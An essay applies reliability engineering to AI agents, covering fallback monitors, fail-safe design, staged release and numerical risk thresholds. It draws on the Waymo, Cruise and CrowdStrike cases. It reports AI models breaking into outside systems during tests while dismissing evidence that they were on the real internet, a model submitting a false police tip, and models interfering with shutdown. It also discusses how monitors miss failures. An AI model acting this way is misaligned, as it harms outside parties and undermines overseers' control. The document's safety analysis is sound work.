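Most AI monitors are themselves AI models, and they can't meet Littlewood and Rushby's condition of being "possibly perfect". A possibly perfect system has to be simple enough, or analysed thoroughly enough, that engineers can reasonably believe it will never fail. A single observed failure disproves that belief. Nobody can verify a large language model to this standard, and testers find mistakes in every one. The operator therefore has to measure how often the monitor misses the main model's real failures.

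Engineers might be able to show that a simple control, such as a short program that refuses any payment above $500 or a network with no outside connection, almost certainly does what they specified. But a control can reliably enforce a narrow rule and still prevent only some of the harm that people care about. The payment program, for example, would allow an agent to make a thousand payments of $499.

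Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish systems by whether engineers can properly assure the guard. In many AI systems they can't, because the guard needs AI to interpret the world. A simple program can work out whether a car will hit an object at a given position and speed, but another program has to recognise the object first. If the guard relies on the main model to detect objects, and that model has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a course that hits the pedestrian.

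In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This is good advice when a simple guard can enforce the key safety requirement, such as a dose limit on a drug pump. It helps less with a general-purpose agent, because recognising harm can be as hard as doing the task.

### When every car asks for help at once

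On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion.

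More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to an account of a March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

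Waymo says the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Such a procedure can work for years while requests are independent, then fail when one event triggers them all at once. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, 15 cars then need help at a time. If the requests are independent, more than 30 cars will need help at once only about 0.02% of the time, so 30 workers seem enough. But if all 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

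The power cut made the cars more likely to need the fallback and the fallback less likely to respond in time. Any estimate based on ordinary days would have missed this. The delays could also make each other worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might mean moving particular cars first, which remote assistance may not be able to do if it treats every car as a separate case.

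Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. When the cars' software was uncertain, they stopped and requested help, as their designers intended. Stopping may have been safe for one car, but it was harmful when hundreds did it in the same streets.

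Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests to remote workers in the next outage, but it also relies more on the cars' automated decisions in the conditions where Waymo had wanted a human to check. Hiring more remote workers would have kept the human check, but Waymo would have had to pay many people to wait for a rare event.

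An operator of AI agents could run into the same problem. If agents ask human reviewers for approval whenever something looks unusual, a bad software update or a major news event could produce thousands of requests within minutes. The reviewers would have to choose between approving requests quickly and leaving the agents stuck.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

Isolation was the main fallback in the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access so that the models could not affect anyone outside, but Anthropic explains that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models' usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, as is standard in such tests. The main remaining protection was the models' own restraint, which also failed.

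The open connection was a hidden fault, the kind that proof testing is meant to find. It caused no visible trouble until a model used it, and even then it could go unnoticed. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. An easy way to look for such a fault would have been to have an automatic check try to reach an outside website before each test and raise an alarm if it succeeded.

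In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also wants its models to behave well, as a second layer of protection, when isolation fails.

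Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that check actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one type of monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because it relied on the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated.

Success on known incidents is limited evidence in any case, because the four incidents spanned only seven runs. Even if a monitor caught all seven, its miss rate on similar runs could still be as high as 35% under the exact version of the 3/n rule.

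A fallback that detects harm afterwards can't undo an irrecoverable failure, but it can prevent the next one if it works quickly enough. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated exercise, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police criticised the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

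An agent that averages one harmful action a day would take about 81 of them in that time. If the operator detected each harmful action within an hour and stopped the agent, there would rarely be more than one. In August, Anthropic announced a faster check that blocks a dangerous action in real time, ends the task and alerts a human (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### Does a fallback lead people to take more risk?

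People may use a fallback to get more out of a system rather than to make it safer. Economists and psychologists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. For instance, drivers might go faster because their car has better brakes.

Some risk compensation is deliberate and sensible. Sha's architecture is meant to let engineers use a fast, complex program that would otherwise be too dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby cite a similar recommendation from aviation guidelines, under which a system can meet the highest assurance level, A, if its monitor meets level A, even if its main part meets only level C. If the monitor is as good as its designers believe, the public is no worse off, and everyone benefits from the better software.

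A fallback becomes dangerous when people overestimate it. As with redundant parts, running more tasks can cancel the benefit. Suppose an operator believes that a fallback misses 1% of failures, when it really misses 30%, and runs ten times as many tasks. The operator expects a tenth of the original harm but causes three times the original harm. Without the fallback, the operator would probably have run only the original number of tasks.

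Trust in isolation may have had a similar effect in Anthropic's tests, because running a model without its cyber safeguards is much easier to justify if you believe it can't reach the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without those safeguards.

The instructions also told the models that they had no internet access. This may have made them more willing to attack, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's experiments, one model stopped when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker hints barely changed its behaviour. Another model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

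Bloomfield and Rushby worry about the opposite temptation, in which developers remove outside checks because their models have improved. If an agent's failure risk falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but the operator removes a fallback that had been stopping 99% of failures, the risk of harm rises from one task in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

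## Can a system be designed so that its failures are harmless?

Redundancy and fallback controls make harm less likely by outvoting, catching or blocking failures. Fail-safe design aims to ensure that when a system does fail, the failure does little harm. Train brakes are the classic example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. If the pipe bursts, the pressure drops and the air in the tanks pushes the brakes on. This design doesn't make the pipe less likely to burst, but it means a burst stops the train instead of leaving it without brakes.

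Let s be the share of failures that end safely. Then:

expected harm per trial = p × [s × harm of a safe failure + (1 - s) × harm of an unsafe failure]

Suppose an AI agent fails on one task in a thousand. In 99.9% of failures it simply stops, which costs $10, and in the rest it does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is about $1.01 per task, compared with $1,000 if every failure were unsafe. But unsafe failures account for about 99% of that $1.01. They happen on one task in a million, or about once a day for an agent that does a million tasks a day. To rely on fail-safe design, an operator needs good evidence about what share of failures are unsafe, as well as how often the agent fails.

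### When stopping is not an option

Unlike a train, which can stop almost anywhere, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, calls a landing system fail-operational if it can complete the landing even if any single component fails after a certain point, such as a set height above the runway. Above that height, the crew can usually abandon the landing and climb away.

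A middle option is also possible, in which a system keeps doing its job safely but less well after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) call such a system fail-degraded in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. For example, some cars have a "limp home" mode that lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed after an engine fault.

Stolte and colleagues argue that these labels apply to particular combinations of faults, and not necessarily to a whole system. For example, a car may have two electric motors that steer it together. If one goes limp and the other is strong enough to steer alone, the faulty motor has failed safe and the steering is fail-operational. If both go limp, the car can't steer, even though each motor has failed in the way its designers intended.

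A fail-safe design has to meet four conditions:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The system can reach it in time.
3. The system enters it by default, or whenever a reliable detector finds a failure.
4. Staying there is harmless.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes an oil train that an engineer parked for the night in July 2013 on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set some hand brakes but released the train's automatic brakes, and was also relying on the locomotives' own air brakes, which one running engine kept supplied with air. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut its engine down, in line with the railway's instructions. This was a safe response to the fire, but it cut off the air supply to brakes that were helping to hold the train. The air slowly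 leaked away, and about an hour after the shutdown the train rolled downhill and derailed in the town, killing 47 people.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. According to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, the taxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and travelled about 20 feet. The DMV found that this manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

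Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software responded to a collision by either moving the car out of traffic, which was meant as a safety feature, or keeping it still, depending on the type of collision. The industry calls the resulting stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that such a state need not have the lowest possible risk.

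In this case, staying still was a safe response after the collision. The car was already stationary 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, but it moved again about a twentieth of a second later.

The main problem was detection. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a review by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. One camera had a view of the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped again only because her trapped body made a wheel slip. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

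Cruise's car was designed to stay still after a collision only if its software classified the collision correctly. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If the car had waited by default, the same classification error would probably have caused only a short delay.

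All 950 driverless systems in the recall had the flaw. After reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 million miles without such a collision to show through driving alone that they happen less than once every 10 million miles. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still in this accident. Requiring the car to stay still after every serious collision until a person releases it would also cover accidents that nobody had simulated, but it would leave more cars blocking the road.

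### What is a safe state for an AI agent?

For a chatbot, the simplest safe state is giving no answer. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person, instead of inventing a conclusion. Refusing in time is easy because nothing has happened yet. But refusing isn't always harmless. If someone asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, a bare refusal may delay treatment, so a safer response would direct them to emergency services. Abstaining also depends on the system detecting that it might be wrong, so a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer won't abstain.

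Asking a person is safe only if the agent waits for the answer and the wait does no harm. Designers must decide what the agent does if nobody replies. If it goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, a reviewer who is too busy to reply in time provides no protection. If it waits indefinitely, delays can add up, as they did when Waymo's taxis all needed help during the San Francisco power cut.

For an agent halfway through a task, stopping may be worse than carrying on. An agent might, for example, move patient records to a new database by deleting each old record and then writing a new one. If someone stops it between the two steps, a record is lost. If the agent instead copies all the records and checks the copies before deleting the originals, someone can stop it at any point before the deletion without losing anything. Where such an order isn't possible, software can sometimes group the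 steps into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves everything as it was.

An agent's work can also continue after the agent stops. The agent may have started other programs, scheduled payments or sent instructions to other agents. Operators therefore need a record of these actions, or harm may continue after they stop the agent.

Some outputs leave no safe state to return to, because nobody can reliably recall an email, a leaked password or instructions for making a weapon. The check has to come before the output leaves the system. For example, holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a monitor time to find a problem. Checking first is harder with chatbots that display an answer as they generate it, because the user may have read the dangerous part before a filter interrupts.

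A stop button works only if someone notices the problem and presses it. If that takes an hour, an agent that does a million tasks a day will complete about 42,000 more. Alternatively, the agent could have permission to work for only one minute at a time, with a monitor renewing it. As with train brakes, losing the signal would then cause the stop, so if the monitor broke and sent nothing, the agent would complete at most about 700 more tasks. This doesn't help if the monitor keeps renewing permission after something has gone wrong. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop must also work without the agent's cooperation.

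### Limiting what a failure can cost

Even if an agent has no completely safe state, its operator can limit the damage from a failure, for instance by making actions reversible. The agent might move files to a holding area, and a separate program could delete them a month later. This protects the files only if the agent can't empty the holding area itself and someone notices the mistake within the month.

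Another way is to narrow what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. The specification would list the tools the agent may use, the actions it must not take and the actions that need a person's confirmation. Because a model may ignore its instructions, they also want the rules built into permissions and separate checks that the agent cannot waive.

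Spending limits can cap financial losses if they apply to the day's total and not just to each payment. But if a thousand copies of an agent share a flaw and each has a limit of $5,000 a day, together they could lose $5 million in one day. An operator who can't afford to lose more than $100,000 in a day needs a limit on the copies' combined spending.

Such limits are useful because they don't depend on p. If the $100,000 limit works, the operator doesn't need to run millions of tests on the model to know the most its agents can spend in a day. But the limit restricts only spending. An agent could still buy something dangerous for $20, or send a defamatory email without spending anything.

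### The CrowdStrike update

Operators can also limit losses through staged release, giving a new version to a small group first and to larger groups only if no problems appear. This is particularly useful against flaws that all copies share, because such a flaw can show up in the first few copies before the rest are in use.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update made the software compare 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that trying to read the missing one crashed the whole computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run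 critical services.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received the update, but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. At the time, the company released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it didn't do this for the kind of update that failed, which it used to respond quickly to new threats. It has since begun releasing these updates in stages too.

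Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the update to 0.1% of the 8.5 million computers first, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them. If the crashes in the first group had stopped the release, only 8,500 computers would have crashed. The table shows what happens if a stage sometimes fails to reveal the fault before the next begins.

| Chance that each stage reveals the fault in time | Expected number of crashed computers |
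|---|---|
| 100% | 8,500 |
| 90% | 31,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 million |
| No staging | 8.5 million |

The middle rows assume that the stages miss the fault independently. If there is a 10% chance that the monitoring misses the fault at every stage, perhaps because crashed computers send no reports, the expected number rises from 31,000 to about 860,000. A release system should therefore treat missing reports as a reason to stop.

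In this case, staging would probably have worked well. The fault crashed computers soon after they received the update, so even a short wait after updating the first group would have revealed it.

### What can staged release miss?

The CrowdStrike fault was present for months before it caused any crashes. It was in a version of the main software that went through the usual tests and staged release and became generally available in February 2024. CrowdStrike then sent out four updates that used the faulty feature, one in March and three in April. All of them worked, because their instructions accepted any value for the 21st piece of information and so never checked it. Staging the main software couldn't expose the fault because nothing had triggered it yet.

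Staged release can also miss rare faults. Suppose an operator gives a new agent 0.1% of a million daily tasks, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful failure on each task. The operator would need to run 3 million tasks, which would take about eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the agent got 10% of the tasks, this would take a month. Staged release is therefore good at finding faults that would affect many users at once, but poor at showing that an agent almost never fails.

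Early users may also differ from later ones. A company's own staff may use an agent for ordinary office work, while later customers connect it to hospital equipment. Other faults appear only on a particular date, or do damage that nobody notices until the next stage has begun. And if a single failure would be irrecoverable for everyone, a small first stage makes that failure less likely at first but doesn't limit the harm if it happens.

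Staging also depends on people reporting failures honestly. Two of Cruise's reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. The regulator discovered this only after requesting the video. If it had relied on the reports, it would have known about the accident another driver started, but not the taxi's dangerous manoeuvre afterwards.

### The cost of stopping too often

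A system that stops whenever something might be wrong will often stop unnecessarily. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day and attempts a harmful action in one of them on average. A monitor catches 99% of these actions, but also stops one normal task in a thousand, or about a thousand a day. If each needless stop costs $5 of someone's time, the monitor costs about $5,000 a day and is worth having only if a harmful action does more than about $5,050 of damage. It would be worth using to prevent the loss of a hospital's records, but not to prevent mistaken payments of $200.

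Needless stops can also cause the kind of harm the monitor is meant to prevent. A car that brakes for a shadow may get hit from behind, and an agent that wrongly freezes a payment may leave someone without medicine. If one needless stop in 10,000 caused harm as serious as the harm the monitor prevented, the thousand daily stops would cause one such harm every ten days, and the monitor would still be well worth using. At one in a thousand, the monitor would cause about as much harm as it prevented.

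If the only options are stopping and carrying on, stopping is better on average when:

chance of danger > cost of stopping / harm that stopping would prevent

For example, if blocking a lane for a minute costs other people $100 in lost time, and moving a car with someone trapped underneath does $10 million of harm, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds one in 100,000. Right after a collision with an object that might be a person, the chance is much higher than that.

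Designers may still be tempted to get the car moving, because people see blocked roads much more often than accidents. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that held up traffic. Koopman suggests the criticism may have influenced the decision to let cars move by themselves after a collision, but considers a brief wait for remote staff justified despite such pressure.

Staged release has a similar drawback. If CrowdStrike waits a day before sending an update to everyone, the remaining customers spend that day without its protection against a new attack. A day's wait may be reasonable for a minor improvement but too long for an urgent defence, although even an urgent update can usually go to a few computers several minutes before the rest.

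Operators can reduce the cost of false alarms by making the stops less drastic. When a monitor flags an agent, it could remove the agent's ability to pay, delete or send anything, while letting it continue to read and draft. If this cuts the cost of a false alarm from $5 to 50 cents, the operator can afford ten times as many, and can set the monitor to react to much weaker signs of danger.

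## What failure risks do regulators and AI developers accept?

Even a well-designed system with good fallbacks carries some risk of serious harm, and someone has to decide whether that risk is small enough. Aviation regulators and industrial safety bodies have long used numbers to decide this, while AI developers and the governments that regulate them mostly rely on qualitative descriptions of acceptable risk.

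### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours began with accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety body, explains the calculation:

1. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours.
2. New aircraft were supposed to be safer, so the target became less than one such accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.
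3. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. A failure condition is a dangerous state such as the loss of all flight controls.
4. Sharing the target equally among them gives each one 10^-7/100, or 10^-9 per hour.

The figure of 100 is a round guess. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would have ten times as many accidents as the target allows.

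If a critical system fails catastrophically once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable for one critical system among many. But if all 100 of an aircraft's failure conditions occurred at exactly that rate, the fleet could expect ten fatal accidents over the same period.

The limit is an average per flight hour, even for systems that an aircraft needs only briefly. According to MathPages, a mathematics website, regulators divide the risk per flight by the average length of a flight. The limit therefore allows a system needed only for landing to fail catastrophically on one landing in a billion if flights average one hour, but on one in 100 million if they average ten hours.

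Regulators allow a failure to be more likely if its effects are less serious. The table gives the approximate limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
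| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

With rare exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. When nobody can calculate a meaningful probability, as with some cabin evacuation equipment, the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

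Aviation also treats software differently from hardware. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C, the industry's software standard, against turning its software levels into failure rates. More critical software must go through a more demanding development process, but nobody has to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a poor precedent for AI, which is also software.

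### Limits for factories and power stations

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdowns, does set numerical failure targets for software, at four safety integrity levels. The table's last column shows how many demands without a failure would support a claim to each level with 95% confidence, according to an annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce.

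| Level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use, must be below | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300,000 |

The figures in the last column come from the 3/n rule with a tenfold safety margin. Under the annex, a level 4 system in continuous use needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

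Engineers choose a level by working backwards from how often the harm may occur. Suppose a chemical plant would explode once every ten years without an automatic shutdown, and its owner may accept no more than one explosion every 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which calls for level 2.

Some AI monitors would not reach even level 1, which requires a shutdown to work more than nine times out of ten. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems the first stage had caught.

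Britain limits the risk to people as well as setting limits for equipment. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, began publishing the levels of risk it considered tolerable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it set the upper limit at a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

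Between those figures, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each face a one-in-20,000 risk of death per year, which is within the limit. A safeguard that halves the risk for £40,000 a year would prevent one death every 40 years, at a cost of £1.6 million. The regulator valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so that cost is not grossly disproportionate and the plant should pay for the safeguard.

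This duty would suit AI better than a risk limit alone. A developer can't show that a model's failure probability is below one in a billion, but can tell that checking the internet connection before a hacking test takes almost no effort and prevents a serious accident.

### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic publishes regular reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it rates the risks in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that AI would automate research too quickly as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by Anthropic's own models and of help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with new chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

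In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In September, Anthropic explained that the incidents had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though in August he had been inclined to call the risk "medium".

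It is hard to settle such a disagreement, because Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition of the terms. The argument behind the August rating shows how much this matters. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model...*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

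For kinds of misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, the post rates the chance of misalignment as high, but the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe and the chance that safeguards would fail to prevent it as low. If misalignment is certain and "low" means one in ten for both, the risk of catastrophe is 1%. If "low" means one in 1,000 for both, the risk is one in a million.

Describing risks in words can also hide mistakes in adding them up, such as a total that is lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", yet suggested that its arguments probably still supported a total risk of "very low".

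METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also questioned February's "very low" rating for automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. The risk may still have been very low, but readers had less reason to trust the rating than its wording suggested.

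A rating can also depend on safeguards that aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, until April 2026, a period that includes the February ratings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic raised a February rating from "very low" to "low" in the bioweapons section of its August report.

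Anthropic does set a numerical warning threshold for automated research: a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Mowshowitz reports a November estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The threshold can't settle this dispute because the estimate runs from just below it to well above it. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

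### What do the laws require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for the probability of such an incident. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic (2026) has recommended a similar definition of catastrophic risk for future legislation.

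The British regulator considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if a single industrial site is likely to have such an accident more than once in 5,000 years. In California, each AI developer decides what probability is acceptable for an accident of about that size.

New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its framework, but the law sets no limit on the probability of failure that they could compare the risk with.

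Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to define measurable risk tiers, explain which tiers they consider acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They also agree not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable, but the code does not set the acceptable level. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may choose whether to include estimates of probability.

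### Sharing out a risk budget

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want AI developers to use explicit limits on risk, such as a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than limits on a model's abilities, but harder to check. They recommend that companies use risk limits to decide which abilities would be too dangerous, then base most decisions on tests for those abilities.

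The physicist Max Tegmark has urged developers to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Compton reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate that risk from known physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems behave.

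If a government did set a limit on the total risk, it would have to share it out, much as aviation regulators did. Suppose it allows a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe caused by AI, and that ten developers each release five models a year:

10^-4 / (10 × 5) = 2 × 10^-6

The risk from each release must then be no more than two in a million. If each model does a million tasks a day for 73 days before its developer replaces it, the limit is about one in 36 trillion per task.

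This budget holds even if failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate risks. But it assumes that old models go out of use. If people keep using every model for ten years, 500 models will eventually share the budget, and each one's share will fall to one in 5 million per year.

Calling a risk "low" is too vague for such a budget, because a risk of 1% would be 5,000 times the limit for one release, while one in a million would be half the limit.

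Developers would also have to count the risk in the same way. Anthropic distinguishes between marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose ten companies offer models that are equally useful for building a weapon, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone uses one of them in an attack. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker could use another, so each company's marginal risk would be close to zero while the public still faced a 1% risk. To keep the total within the budget, companies would have to count absolute risk.

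### Are numerical limits a mistake?

One objection is that the numbers would be invented, because testing can't verify such small probabilities. Daniels and Tudor also doubt that most software has a stable failure rate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody can verify the strictest limits for complex software, but they don't conclude that the limits are meaningless. They see no good reason to exempt software from numerical limits if society sets them for the other risks of an aircraft or a power station.

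Developers might also change an inconvenient limit. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds had missed. He would still prefer them to keep to their thresholds, even when this has drawbacks, because companies in a hurry to release a model are likely to find excuses. A limit set by a regulator would be harder for developers to rewrite, though the regulator would still depend heavily on their estimates.

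A limit can also become a target. A developer whose system carries only half the permitted risk might accept the rest to release it sooner. The British duty to keep reducing risk is a good safeguard against this because it applies even to a company well within the limit.

### Who may accept the remaining risk?

The most common argument for accepting some risk is that the benefits are worth it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models have solved two open problems in black hole physics. Anthropic also claimed in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. But Anthropic made this judgment itself, and it profits from the models it decides to release.

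A stronger argument for accepting a failure risk is that the alternative may be riskier. Littlewood and Strigini note that surgeons often make mistakes, so even a moderately reliable surgical robot might make patients safer. If surgeons made a fatal error in one operation in 1,000 and a robot in one in 2,000, using the robot for a million operations would save 500 lives. Littlewood and Strigini add that military aircraft often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because a simpler and more reliable design might be easier for an enemy to defeat.

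AI developers can similarly argue that if they stopped, less careful companies would take their place. But hospitals have records of what happens when surgeons operate, while nobody has a record of what happens when a leading AI company stops. Every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can also use this argument, so it could justify all of them continuing.

Using a system also teaches people how it fails. Anthropic gives this as one reason for studying sabotage by today's models, since it expects to face harder versions of the same problems later. It tried its unreleased "Model 2" in areas with better controls before using it widely within the company. This is sensible as long as the failures are recoverable.

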